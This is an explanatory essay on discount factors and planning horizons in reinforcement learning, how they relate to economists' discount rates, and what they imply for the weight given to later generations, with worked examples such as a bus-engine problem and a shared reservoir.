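# Discount factors and planning horizons in AI objectives, and what they imply about later generations

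## What do discount factors, horizons and time preference mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns, mostly by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number that the designers assign to outcomes such as points won in a game, a correct answer or a machine's output. It comes in over time, so the designers also need a rule for weighing a unit of reward next year against a unit now. They usually use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies reward once for every step of delay. The main alternative is a cut-off after which reward stops counting. Economists use a similar rule, the discount rate, to compare costs and benefits that fall in different years. For about a century, they and philosophers have argued over what it implies for people who do not exist yet.

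### Reward over time

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the present state and action, not on how that state was reached. The agent is the system that chooses the actions, and its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation.

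In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) works through a decision process small enough to solve by hand. Each period, a manager either keeps or replaces a bus engine, which has either low or high mileage. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, with a 50% chance that the mileage is high by the next period. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns only 0.2, and the mileage stays high. Replacing the engine costs 0.5 and always returns the mileage to low. Should the manager replace a high-mileage engine?

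That depends on how much later earnings count. Write R₀ for the reward now, R₁ for the reward one step later, and so on. The agent's objective is the expected value of the discounted sum

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

where γ is the discount factor. Rawat sets γ = 0.9. A manager who keeps the worn engine for ever then collects 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), which comes to 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. For a manager who always replaces a worn engine, let L be the value of starting with low mileage and H the value of starting with high mileage. Then H = −0.5 + 0.9L, because replacement costs 0.5 and leads to a low-mileage engine one step later, and L = 1 + 0.9 × (L + H)/2, because a low-mileage engine is as likely as not to wear out. Solving the pair gives L ≈ 5.34 and H ≈ 4.31. Replacement wins easily, 4.31 against 2.

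If γ is 0.5 instead, keeping the worn engine forever is worth 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Paying for a new one is worth about 0.23, even if the manager makes the best possible choices from then on, so the best policy is to run the worn engine indefinitely. The best policy changes at a γ of about 0.61. This change is due only to the weight on later reward, because the costs, the output and the odds of wear stay the same.

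Discounting also keeps the sum finite. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, point out. With γ = 1 and no end date, a policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 0.5 at every step both add up to infinity, and the plain sum cannot rank them. (One way round this is the average-reward criterion, which ranks policies by their long-run reward per step.)

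The quantity 1/(1 − γ) also measures roughly how far ahead an agent looks. Chen and colleagues note that it is commonly called the effective horizon and is proportional to the number of steps in which a reward loses half its weight. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps. The first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight, the next 100 carry about 23%, and a reward loses half its weight every 69 steps. Most of the weight therefore falls within the effective horizon, but rewards beyond it still count. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, by the share of the total weight that one is willing to leave out. If that share is 1%, the horizon for γ = 0.99 is 459 steps. When γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls an agent with that objective completely myopic.

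With a fixed horizon, reward up to some step m counts, usually in full, and reward after step m doesn't count at all. If each step is one year, a fixed horizon of 50 years gives full weight to reward in year 50 and none to reward in year 51, whereas a discount factor of 0.99 gives the two years almost the same weight, about 60%. Because the sum of rewards has a last term, it stays finite without discounting, and Murphy notes that designers can then set γ = 1.

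Many tasks have a natural end but no fixed length. A game finishes when somebody wins, and a conversation with a chatbot finishes when the user leaves. Researchers call such a stretch of interaction an episode. The reward count stops when an episode ends and starts again from zero in the next one. Training for language models often has this form. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models a language model's reasoning about a question as a Markov decision process with a finite number of steps and a reward from a checking procedure called a verifier. Any effects the answer has on the world after the last step add nothing to the sum, whether γ is 0.9 or 1. So if the episode is short, even an undiscounted objective can give zero weight to almost all of the future.

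### From steps to years

A discount factor applies per step, and a step can last a year or a hundredth of a second. The number on its own therefore does not reveal how far ahead, in calendar time, an agent's objective reaches. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, give the conversion. If reward should keep a fraction γ of its weight per unit of time, and a step lasts Δt of those units, then the factor per step is

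γ(step) = γ^Δt.

Economists quote yearly discount rates instead of factors. A yearly rate q corresponds to a yearly factor of 1/(1 + q), so with n steps in a year the factor per step, γ(step), is (1 + q)^(−1/n). Conversely, q = γ(step)^(−n) − 1. When q is small, 1 − γ(step) is close to q/n.

The weight that a discount factor of γ = 0.99 gives to the distant future depends on the length of the time step. With a step of one year, the discount rate is about 1% a year, and a reward 100 years away keeps 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its weight. With a step of one day, the rate is roughly 3,800% a year. The same century then contains 36,500 steps, and the reward's weight falls to 0.99^36,500, or about 10^−159, which is effectively zero.

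Designers can also start from an annual rate and calculate the γ it requires. Suppose they want a rate of 0.1% a year, which the economist Nicholas Stern used for pure time preference in a 2007 review of climate policy. That rate leaves about 90% of the weight after a century and 37% after a thousand years. If the agent acts once a second, γ must be only about 3 × 10^−11 below 1. A computer that stored γ as a 32-bit floating-point number, a common format in machine learning, would round it to exactly 1 because the format cannot represent such a small difference from 1.

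| Length of a step | Effective horizon at γ = 0.99 | Weight left after 100 years at γ = 0.99 | Gap between γ and 1 that gives 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 100 years | 37% | 1 × 10^−3 |
| Month | about 8 years | 0.0006% | 8 × 10^−5 |
| Day | 100 days | about 10^−159 | 3 × 10^−6 |
| Second | 100 seconds | about 10^−13,800,000 | 3 × 10^−11 |

Tallec and colleagues observe that if engineers shorten the step and leave γ unchanged, the horizon in physical time shrinks with the step, and the agent becomes more and more short-sighted. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026) compares controllers that act at different intervals for an experimental engine in which detonation waves travel round a ring-shaped chamber. To make the comparison, it fixes the horizon in physical time first and then calculates γ as 1 − (step length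 / horizon). A step of 10 time units and a horizon of 100 give γ = 0.9. Halving the step would give 0.95 by this formula and 0.949 by the power rule above. For short steps, the two methods give nearly the same γ.

The horizons in published systems are often very short by human standards. In Murphy's illustration, γ = 0.95 with steps of a tenth of a second means a horizon of 2 seconds. An older but well-documented example is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports steps of 0.133 seconds and, for the agent in its experiment on horizons, γ = 0.9993, which it gives as a horizon of 180 seconds. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or about 20,000 steps, so at the start of a game, a reward at the end had less than a millionth of its full weight. When the team resumed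 training with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes, the agent won more often, though each extension helped less than the one before.

Long-running processes have discount factors much closer to 1. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an industrial process with one decision an hour and a 70% chance of still running after 20 years, and treats γ as the probability that the process survives each hour. Twenty years contain 175,200 hours, so γ^175,200 = 0.7 and γ ≈ 0.999998, a yearly discount rate of about 1.8%. This hourly factor differs from the daily factor of 0.99 by only about 1%, but its effective horizon is around 56 years rather than 100 days.

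### The economists' rate

In economics the usual starting point is a formula that takes its name from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published a theory of optimal saving in 1928. The formula itself does not appear in that paper, as Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, point out, but it expresses the attitude to saving that Ramsey worked out there. It reads

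r = δ + ηg.

Here r is the consumption discount rate, the yearly rate at which extra consumption of goods and services counts for less the later it comes. Consumption per person grows at the yearly rate g. The parameter η (eta) measures how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people get richer. If η = 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much welfare from one more unit. Pure time preference, δ, is the yearly rate at which welfare itself counts for less the later it comes.

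To derive the formula, suppose one more unit of consumption adds c^(−η) to the welfare of a person who already consumes c. If consumption grows at the rate g, then after t years a person consumes e^(gt) times as much as today, and the extra unit brings e^(−ηgt) times as much welfare as it would now. Pure time preference multiplies the weight on that welfare by e^(−δt). The product of these two factors is e^(−(δ + ηg)t), so the extra unit is discounted at the yearly rate δ + ηg.

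The discount rate r combines two different reasons for giving less weight to a later benefit. Suppose one society has δ = 0, η = 1 and growth of 2% a year, and another has δ = 2% and no growth. Both have r = 2%, so in both an extra unit of goods a century from now counts for about 14% of what it counts for today. In the growing society, people will be about seven times as rich by then, so an extra unit will do them about a seventh as much good. In the stagnant society, people will be as well off as they are today, so the unit will do them just as much good, but it still counts for 86% less because of δ.

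The difference between the two is clearest when the benefit is welfare rather than goods. Suppose a treatment spares someone a certain amount of pain a hundred years from now. The growing society counts that relief in full, while the stagnant one counts it at 14%. Only δ affects how much a later person matters, because it reduces the weight given to their welfare, whereas ηg reflects how much they benefit from an extra unit of goods. The growth term would apply equally between a rich and a poor person alive on the same day. If later people are poorer than people today, g is negative and an extra unit of goods for them counts for more.

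Tarsney's *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* also separates ethical arguments for pure time preference from economic arguments that use time as a proxy for growth and the falling value of extra consumption. The proxy can fail, and Tarsney concludes that over the long spans of climate policy a discount rate is at best a poor stand-in for the considerations behind it. Published figures don't always measure pure time preference alone. The formula in HM Treasury's *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis* replaces δ with a broader "utility discount rate" that includes pure time preference as one component. Stern's 0.1% is entirely an allowance for the risk of human extinction, so it expresses no preference for earlier people as such. Whether δ should be above zero for any other reason has long been disputed; Ramsey himself called the practice "ethically indefensible".

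How the engineers' factor relates to the economists' rates depends on what the reward measures. If it measures goods or money, the yearly equivalent of γ corresponds to discounting at the rate r. If it measures people's welfare, the corresponding rate is δ, with a yearly factor of 1/(1 + δ). If it measures points in a video game, the formula is the same but no later person is involved. In economics, Rawat writes, the discount factor encodes an agent's willingness to trade the present for the future, while in reinforcement learning it is often a setting that the user tunes. Pitis (2019) writes in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that nobody had established that a fixed discount factor suits general-purpose use, for instance as a model of human preferences.

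This hardly matters for a game that lasts 45 minutes, but it matters a good deal for a system that plans energy supply, public investment or medical research over generations, and whose reward is meant to track how well people's lives go. When its designers choose a discount factor or a cut-off date, are they deciding how much later people count? If so, is there a choice that is fair to those people, mathematically well defined and safe to build?

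## Is an AI's discount factor a moral position or a computational device?

Engineers usually set a discount factor below 1 to help a learning algorithm settle on a good answer with limited data and computing time, and they are rarely thinking about later generations. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) distinguish two cases. In some tasks, delay makes a reward worth less, for instance because money could have earned interest in the meantime, and the discount factor is part of the task description. In other tasks, a later reward is worth as much as an earlier one, and designers add a discount factor only because their solution method needs it. They call this second case artificial discounting.

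### Why engineers discount

Besides keeping the sum of rewards finite, discounting makes the standard algorithms converge. The value of a state is the discounted reward an agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. One common algorithm starts with a guess V at the value of every state and improves it by repeating the Bellman update, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

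(TV)(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

The new estimate for state s is the reward for the best action plus γ times the average of the old estimates for the states that may follow, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′. Now take any two guesses, V and U. In every state,

|(TV)(s) − (TU)(s)| ≤ γ × max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) |V(s′) − U(s′)|

≤ γ × (the largest gap between V and U in any state).

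The rewards cancel, two maxima over the same actions differ by at most the largest difference for any single action, and an average never exceeds its largest term. Each update therefore shrinks the largest gap to at most γ times its previous size. Rawat credits this result, the contraction property, to the statistician David Blackwell, who proved it in 1965. If U is the true value function, which the update leaves unchanged, the gap is the error in the guess. At γ = 0.9, 44 updates are enough to cut the error a hundredfold. Guaranteeing the same reduction takes 459 updates at γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1, the inequality shows only that the error will not grow, and Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the basic algorithm may then never converge.

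Another advantage of discounting is lower variance. An agent that isn't given the probabilities of different outcomes has to estimate values from sample runs, and every extra step adds noise. If the noise is independent and equally large at each step, the variance of the discounted sum is 1/(1 − γ²) times the variance of a single step, which is about 5 times at γ = 0.9 and 50 times at γ = 0.99. But if the designers care about the long run, a low γ also biases the estimate, because it gives later rewards too little weight.

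Something similar happens when an agent plans with a model of the world that it has learned from data. With a longer horizon, more policies could turn out to be the best, so an agent with a rough model is more likely to choose one that looks good only because of the model's mistakes. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports experiments by Jiang and colleagues in which intermediate discount factors did best and the best factor rose as the agent's model became more accurate. *POMRL* (2022) builds on this by defining the optimal effective planning horizon as the one whose γ minimises the loss from planning with an imperfect model. Amit, Meir and Ciosek proved in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that, for several learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regularisation term, a penalty that keeps a system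 from fitting noise in its data.

In this work, designers use one discount factor to judge how good a policy is, and the agent uses another, often lower, to find a policy. A designer can hold that reward in year 50 matters as much as reward today and still have the agent plan with γ = 0.95, because the agent's forecasts for year 50 are poor. The lower factor then reflects the limits of the agent's predictions rather than the designer's values.

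Sometimes the lower factor doesn't change the agent's behaviour. If a decision process has finitely many states and actions, there is a critical discount factor above which the same policy is optimal for every factor up to 1. In the bus-engine problem it is about 0.61, and any factor between that and 1 gives the same maintenance schedule, so an engineer may as well choose one that makes the computation converge quickly. Below the critical value, a factor chosen for computational convenience changes what the agent does. Dewanto and Gallagher add that the critical value is hard to determine in advance.

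### The factor as a preference

Economists usually use the discount factor differently. Rawat describes economics as an "inference culture", in which researchers try to infer people's preferences and beliefs from their behaviour, and reinforcement learning as a "control culture", in which researchers take the objective as given and look for the best way to achieve it. For an economist, γ = 0.9 in the bus-engine problem is a claim about how much the manager values the future, which may be false.

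The economists' reading is founded on a well-known 1960 result by Tjalling Koopmans, who showed that a few conditions on preferences lead to discounting by a constant factor. Rawat's short account relies on two of these conditions, stationarity and impatience. Stationarity means that preferences depend on relative delays, not calendar dates. Impatience means preferring the earlier of two otherwise equal rewards.

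The argument is easiest to follow if one also assumes that the periods are independent, meaning that the trade-off between two periods doesn't depend on what happens in the others. A stream of outcomes is then worth w₀u₀ + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …, where uₜ is the utility in period t and wₜ is its weight. If two streams begin with the same outcome, stationarity requires that their ranking stay the same when one deletes that first period and moves everything else one period earlier. This changes the weights on the remaining outcomes from w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on to w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on. Both sets of weights rank every pair of streams the same way only if the first set is a constant multiple of the second. If that multiple is γ, then w₁ = γw₀, w₂ = γw₁, and in general wₜ = γᵗw₀. Impatience requires w₁ to be smaller than w₀, so γ is below 1.

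For a single saver, impatience is a matter of taste. But if u₀ is the welfare of one generation and u₁ the welfare of the next, impatience means giving the earlier generation more weight, which is the point in dispute. Someone who rejects impatience can keep stationarity and set γ = 1, at least for plans of finite length.

One possible reason to discount that doesn't depend on taste is consistency over time. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate a failure of consistency with a gym membership. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefit has a reward of 30. The agent discounts hyperbolically, with a weight of 1/(1 + t) on reward t steps away. Before joining, it values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it joins. Once it is a member, it values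 exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it doesn't exercise. Only exponential weights, γᵗ, never produce such a reversal, and they avoid it for every γ from 0 to 1, including 1. Consistency is therefore a reason to use a constant factor, but not a reason to make it less than 1.

Pitis proposed seven axioms for the preferences of artificial agents. These preferences are over "prospects", each a state together with a plan for acting from then on. Four of the axioms are standard conditions for maximising expected utility. A fifth makes the agent indifferent between plans that lead to identical behaviour. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank plans the same way just before and just after it takes an action. The seventh, horizon continuity, is a mild form of impatience. It requires that if the agent follows a plan for n steps and then does something else, the utility approaches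 that of the full plan as n grows.

Dynamic consistency does most of the work. Utility just before an action and expected utility just after it rank the same plans in the same order, and two expected-utility scales with the same ranking can differ only by a constant and a positive multiplier. Hence

U(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) × E[U(s′)],

where U(s, a) is the utility of taking action a in state s and then following the plan. The constant is the reward, and the multiplier is the discount factor. Nothing in the argument makes the multiplier the same in every state, or keeps it below 1. Suppose it is 1.2 for ten steps and 0.95 from then on. The weight on reward rises to about six times its starting level and takes another 36 steps to fall back below it. If the rewards were the welfare of successive generations, some later people would count for more than those alive at the start. Horizon continuity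 rules out only that such weights persist for ever.

Earlier theorists concluded that the discount factor can never exceed 1 because they assumed that an agent can rank every conceivable sequence of events and that all utilities are bounded. A factor above 1 breaks the bound if the same step repeats forever. Pitis replies that many such sequences cannot happen, and that a chess program doesn't need to evaluate a game in which one player makes the same opening move forever.

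*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) reaches a related result without the seventh axiom. It restricts the discount factor to values from 0 to 1 but allows it to equal 1 at every step. An agent whose factor is always 1, facing even odds of two histories, is indifferent to which of them an extra step delays, even if one is much better than the other. So the axioms of rational choice allow both an agent that treats early and late alike and one that doesn't. Designers who want to justify a particular γ for a plan that affects later people need some other argument.

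### When the factor has moral content

A discount factor commits its users to a view about later people when three things are true together: the reward at each step measures the welfare of the people living then, the plan spans generations, and exchanging the welfare of two generations changes the ranking of plans. Economists call the requirement that such an exchange make no difference anonymity. If all three hold, γ expresses pure time preference. (A factor that stands for the chance that people will exist at all is a separate case, because the exchange then changes the expected total without anyone's welfare counting for less.)

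The discount factor used to train OpenAI Five, a game-playing agent, makes a reward count for less at the end of a match than at the start. But the rewards track progress towards winning a video game, and a match is too short to involve later generations, so its developers could reasonably judge the factor by how often the agent won.

A planner for a shared resource is different. Suppose three generations, 30 years apart, depend on one underground reservoir. A planning system can drain it quickly, which gives them 10, 6 and 2 units of welfare respectively, or share it out, which gives them 5, 6 and 8. The reward is welfare itself, so the figures already reflect any growth in incomes.

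| Rule for later welfare | Total if drained | Total if shared | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 18.0 | 19.0 | Share |
| 0.1% a year | 17.7 | 18.4 | Share |
| 1% a year | 15.6 | 13.9 | Drain |
| 3% a year | 12.8 | 8.8 | Drain |
| Cut-off after 50 years | 16.0 | 11.0 | Drain |

Applying the exchange test means swapping the first generation's 10 units under the draining plan with the third generation's 2. Without discounting, the total stays at 18. With discounting at 1% a year, it falls from 15.6 to 12.0, although the same amounts of welfare go to the same number of people, so discounting fails the test. A fixed planning horizon, which Skalse and Abate treat as another discount function, also fails because here it removes the third generation from the calculation.

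The system's choice changes at a discount rate of about 0.3% a year, which is a γ of roughly 0.99975 if it acts once a month. An engineer who picked 0.999 because training was stable there would have set a rate of 1.2% a year, and the system would drain the reservoir. The effect on the third generation is the same whether or not anybody meant this as a judgement about them. The critical discount factor can therefore be used to test claims that γ is only a computational device. If the chosen plan stays the same as γ approaches 1, the claim holds for that problem. If the plan changes, as it does here, engineers who chose γ for convenience have also decided who gets the water.

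The same check applies to any system whose reward represents welfare over several generations, including the learning systems researchers have tried on climate policy.

### Language-model training

Current language models are also trained with reinforcement learning, but mostly without discounting. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, find that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1 and that developers rarely explore other values. A step is normally one token, which is a word or piece of a word. An episode is one response, which ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length. The model usually receives a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer.

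In this setting, a lower discount factor γ would favor short answers. With a single reward at the end of a response of T tokens, the first token receives γ^(T−1) times that reward. At γ = 0.99, the first token receives about 37% of the reward for a correct answer of 100 tokens and about 0.004% for one of 1,000. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers could use γ to control length, which they now do mostly by building penalties for long answers into the reward.

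Training episodes are longer for agents, models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts this with tuning a model on human preferences, where the episode has a single step, the whole response. Its general formula for agent training includes a discounted sum. But in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the objective is the expected value of a single reward given when the interaction ends, with no discount factor. *AdaStep* (2026) includes the discount factor γ in its decision process, but the agent receives a reward only at the last step, 1 for success or 0 for failure.

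The practice of discounting comes from older branches of the field. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) compares two popular training methods on classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, each with its standard settings. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which predates the boom in language models, used a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 and runs of 128 steps. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores several attempts at the same task against one another, used γ = 1 and complete episodes. PPO performed similarly with either value of γ, though 0.99 did better on a simulated running robot.

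Some language models are exceptions too. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports a score of 88.1% on a set of school mathematics problems with γ = 0.98, against 87.1% with γ = 1. In *Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents* (2026), Liang, Zhou and colleagues train a model to operate computers and discount its reward for correctly predicting the next few actions. In *GEM* (2025), a small model had to guess a number between 1 and 50 and learned after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. With smaller values of γ, the model needed fewer turns, approaching the roughly 5.6 that repeatedly halving the range would take. *GEM* describes this incentive to use fewer turns as incompatible with GRPO, whose users have instead adjusted the maximum number of turns.

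In all of these cases, γ governs how quickly a model finishes a task. The reward measures success at mathematics, guessing or clicking, and the episode ends long before another generation could appear in it. So choosing γ = 1 or γ = 0.98 for a language model's training does not express a view about how much people in the 23rd century matter. Such training can give weight to later people only through the reward, for example if a grader marks down advice that would harm them.

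### Can the reward undo the discount?

That possibility raises a serious objection to singling out γ as the part of the objective that expresses an ethical position. An agent maximises a combination of reward and discount factor, and a change in one can cancel a change in the other.

The simplest way to cancel a discount factor is to scale the rewards by date. Suppose γ is 0.98 a year, so that welfare a century away keeps about 13% of its weight. If the designers also multiply the reward in year t by 0.98^(−t), which is about 7.5 after a century, every generation counts equally again. Designers can also put the discounting in the rewards. Bowling and colleagues describe a set-up in which the designer gives the agent rewards that are already discounted and the agent just adds them up. Someone who inspected the agent's code would find no discounting, yet its objective could give people a century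 from now about an eighth of the weight of people today.

Pitis proved that for any discount factor γ from 0 up to but not including 1, some reward function that doesn't depend on the date keeps the originally best policy optimal. It sets the reward for an action to U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)], where U* is utility under that policy. In the bus-engine problem with its original factor of 0.9, replacing a worn engine has a long-run value of 4.31 and keeping it has a value of 4.08. A myopic agent, with γ = 0, will also replace the engine if its immediate rewards are 4.31 for replacing and 4.08 for keeping. It behaves just like the far-sighted manager because its designers have already included the long-run consequences in its immediate rewards.

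Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a training method. They lower the factor from γ to λγ, where λ lies between 0 and 1, and add to each reward the term (1 − λ)γE[h(s′)]. Here h(s′) is an estimate of how much the next state is worth in the long run, so the extra term is a reward for what the agent leaves behind. If h equals the true value function V*, the two changes cancel:

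R + (1 − λ)γE[V*(s′)] + λγE[V*(s′)] = R + γE[V*(s′)].

The best policy is then the same for every λ, including λ = 0, at which the agent considers only its next step. For the reservoir, this would mean rewarding a short-horizon system for the water still in the ground. Draining gives the present generation 10 and leaves water worth 6 + 2 = 8 to later people. Sharing gives the present generation 5 and leaves water worth 14. An agent that adds the two numbers gets 18 for draining and 19 for sharing, so it shares the water, as an undiscounted planner would.

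A person's or an agent's time preference is difficult to infer from behaviour. Skalse and Abate study inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward function from observed actions. Many reward functions fit the same actions, even when the algorithm is given the agent's discounting method. If the agent discounts non-exponentially, as people often seem to, its actions may not contain enough information to work out which policy would best serve its preferences.

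These results show that γ alone does not encode an ethic. The morally relevant quantity is the weight that the whole objective gives to people at each date, meaning how much the objective's total rises if they receive one more unit of welfare. If the reward in year t is welfare times some multiplier m, that weight is m × γᵗ, so calculating it requires knowing m as well as γ.

But the objection has limits. If the reward is only people's welfare, m is 1 in every year and γᵗ is the whole weight. To cancel the discount, designers have to deliberately make the reward differ from the welfare of the people alive at that step, either by inflating it or by adding a term for what remains. If a team uses welfare as the reward and picks γ to ensure convergence, its system will treat later people as less important.

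Inflating rewards to cancel the discount also defeats the discount's purpose of keeping the sum finite. If rewards grow by a factor of 1/γ at every step, the discounted sum equals the undiscounted sum of the original rewards, which can be infinite over an endless horizon.

Pitis's equivalence covers only the best policy. In one example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down a level but not climb back. The low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. With γ fixed at 0.9 and the rewards set to fit the best route from each path, staying on the high path is valued at −30 and staying on the middle path at −20. This wrongly ranks the middle path above the high one, and the same reversal occurs for every fixed γ below 1. It wouldn't affect an agent that always found the best route, but real systems often settle for worse ones. Two objectives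 with the same best plan for later generations may differ on which of two flawed plans treats them worse.

We can learn more about an agent's discount factor from its complete preference ranking than from its behaviour. Bowling and colleagues showed that if an agent's preferences over all possible histories satisfy their axioms, those preferences determine the discount factor γ, and the reward up to a change of scale. A designer who writes down such a ranking has therefore fixed γ. But the result depends on how we describe histories. If each step includes the calendar date, a rule that discounts welfare by 2% a year can be written with γ = 1 and a reward that depends on the date. The exchange test avoids this problem by using the ranking itself. It checks whether a plan ranks lower after 10 units of welfare move from an early generation to a late one and 2 units move back.

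The bonus that makes up for the future value lost by lowering the discount factor needs particular care, because it depends on the estimate h. Cheng and colleagues tested their method on a row of ten states, with a reward of 0.1 nearby on the left and a loss of 0.2 at the start of the path to the right. At γ = 0.9 the best policy was to go right. When they halved the discount factor without adding a bonus, the agent became short-sighted. A bonus based on the short-sighted policy's own values did not correct this, but one based on a random policy's values did, because those values, though low, rose and fell in the same places as the true ones.

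The reservoir planner could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its designers value the remaining water by discounting later welfare at 3% a year. That water is then worth 2.8 units if the present generation drains the reservoir and 3.8 if it shares. Draining reduces the value of the remaining water by 1 unit but gains the present generation 5, so the system drains the reservoir, even though its own γ is 0 and plays no part in the decision. To value the water, the designers first have to decide how much the third generation's welfare counts.

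## Should the welfare of later people count for less?

In the reservoir example, discounting welfare at 1% a year left the third generation with 2 units instead of 8. Many philosophers and economists think that nobody could justify such a rate to the people who lose by it, and that δ should be zero apart from an allowance for the chance that later people never exist. Others accept equal weight as an ideal but think that people alive today would have to sacrifice far too much, or that governments should respect the preferences people show when they save and spend. A few defend some favouritism towards the near future because the next generation are our children.

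### The case for equal weight

In *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) ask readers to compare two lives that are identical except that one starts later. Anyone who gives the later life less weight has to justify this by a difference between the two people, and the only difference is when they are born. But a date of birth doesn't make someone's needs less pressing or make the person less deserving, as the political philosopher Simon Caney has argued. So the two lives should have the same weight, which means that δ = 0. If δ were 2% a year, a life that starts in 35 years would count for half as much as the same life starting today, which Chichilnisky and colleagues call discriminating by date of birth.

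The same reasoning is hardly controversial when applied to place. If a charity could relieve equally severe pain in a nearby town or in one 1,000 kilometres away, at the same cost and with the same chance of success, nobody would propose counting the distant patients' pain for 2% less per hundred kilometres. Delay, like distance, often comes with factors that do matter, such as differences in wealth, but planners can account for those separately. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in 1984 that even if most later people are better off than we are, some will be worse off. A discount rate applied to everyone born in the same century would also give less weight to the welfare of these worse-off people.

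Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, argued that, judged impartially, a person's happiness is worth the same whenever that person lives. The economist Arthur Pigou blamed pure time preference on a defective "telescopic faculty". Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, attributed it to "weakness of the imagination". Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, remarks that Ramsey's sentence expresses a belief without arguing for it. The argument comes from comparing identical lives lived at different times, and one doesn't have to be a utilitarian to accept it. John Rawls, probably the best-known critic of utilitarianism in the 20th century, also saw no grounds for discounting later well-being out of pure time preference.

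### Would equal weight ask too much?

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought equal treatment of generations a reasonable moral requirement and still rejected δ = 0. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, developed an argument from Koopmans about how much the present would have to give up. (Koopmans also found a logical difficulty with equal treatment over an endless future, which is a separate problem.)

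Suppose every generation has an income of 100, in goods that nobody can store. Only the first generation can invest, and each unit it gives up provides half a unit to every later generation. Let welfare be the logarithm of consumption, which is the case η = 1. If the first generation gives up 99 units, it loses about 4.6 units of welfare. Each later generation then consumes 149.5 instead of 100 and gains about 0.4. The combined gains of 12 later generations exceed the loss, and infinitely many more generations follow.

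Giving up another 0.9 would lower the first generation's welfare by a further 2.3 units and raise each later generation's by only 0.003. The total gain takes about 770 generations to exceed the loss, but with δ = 0 and no end date it eventually does. However much the first generation gives up, short of everything, giving up a little more is always better. A lower return would only mean that the gain took longer to exceed the loss. With discounting and generations 30 years apart, the best sacrifice is about 91 units at 0.1% a year, about 23 at 1%, and nothing at 1.5%.

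One could object that real investments are open to later generations as well. Arrow replied that an acceptable ranking should work for any physically possible set of options, but also considered the more realistic case. Suppose capital earns a constant yearly return α and every generation can save. On the best path, the consumption discount rate equals the return, because otherwise people could do better by saving a little more or a little less. So α = δ + ηg. If people save a share s of their income, capital and consumption both grow at the rate g = sα. Putting this into the first equation gives

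s = (α − δ) / (ηα).

With δ = 0, the share of income people should save is 1/η, whatever the return. Arrow took η to be 1.5 or less, which implies saving at least two-thirds of income. Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". In Ramsey's earlier illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300, which Ramsey admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Arrow concluded that δ must be positive, and very tentatively proposed about 1% a year.

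But changing either δ or η could lower the saving rate. Dasgupta used the same formula with a return of 4% and δ = 0.1% to show how much the rate depends on η. The first column of figures below follows that calculation, and the other two use higher values of δ.

| η | Share of income saved at δ = 0.1% | At δ = 1% | At δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 75% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% |
| 2 | 49% | 38% | 13% |
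| 3 | 32% | 25% | 8% |
| 4 | 24% | 19% | 6% |

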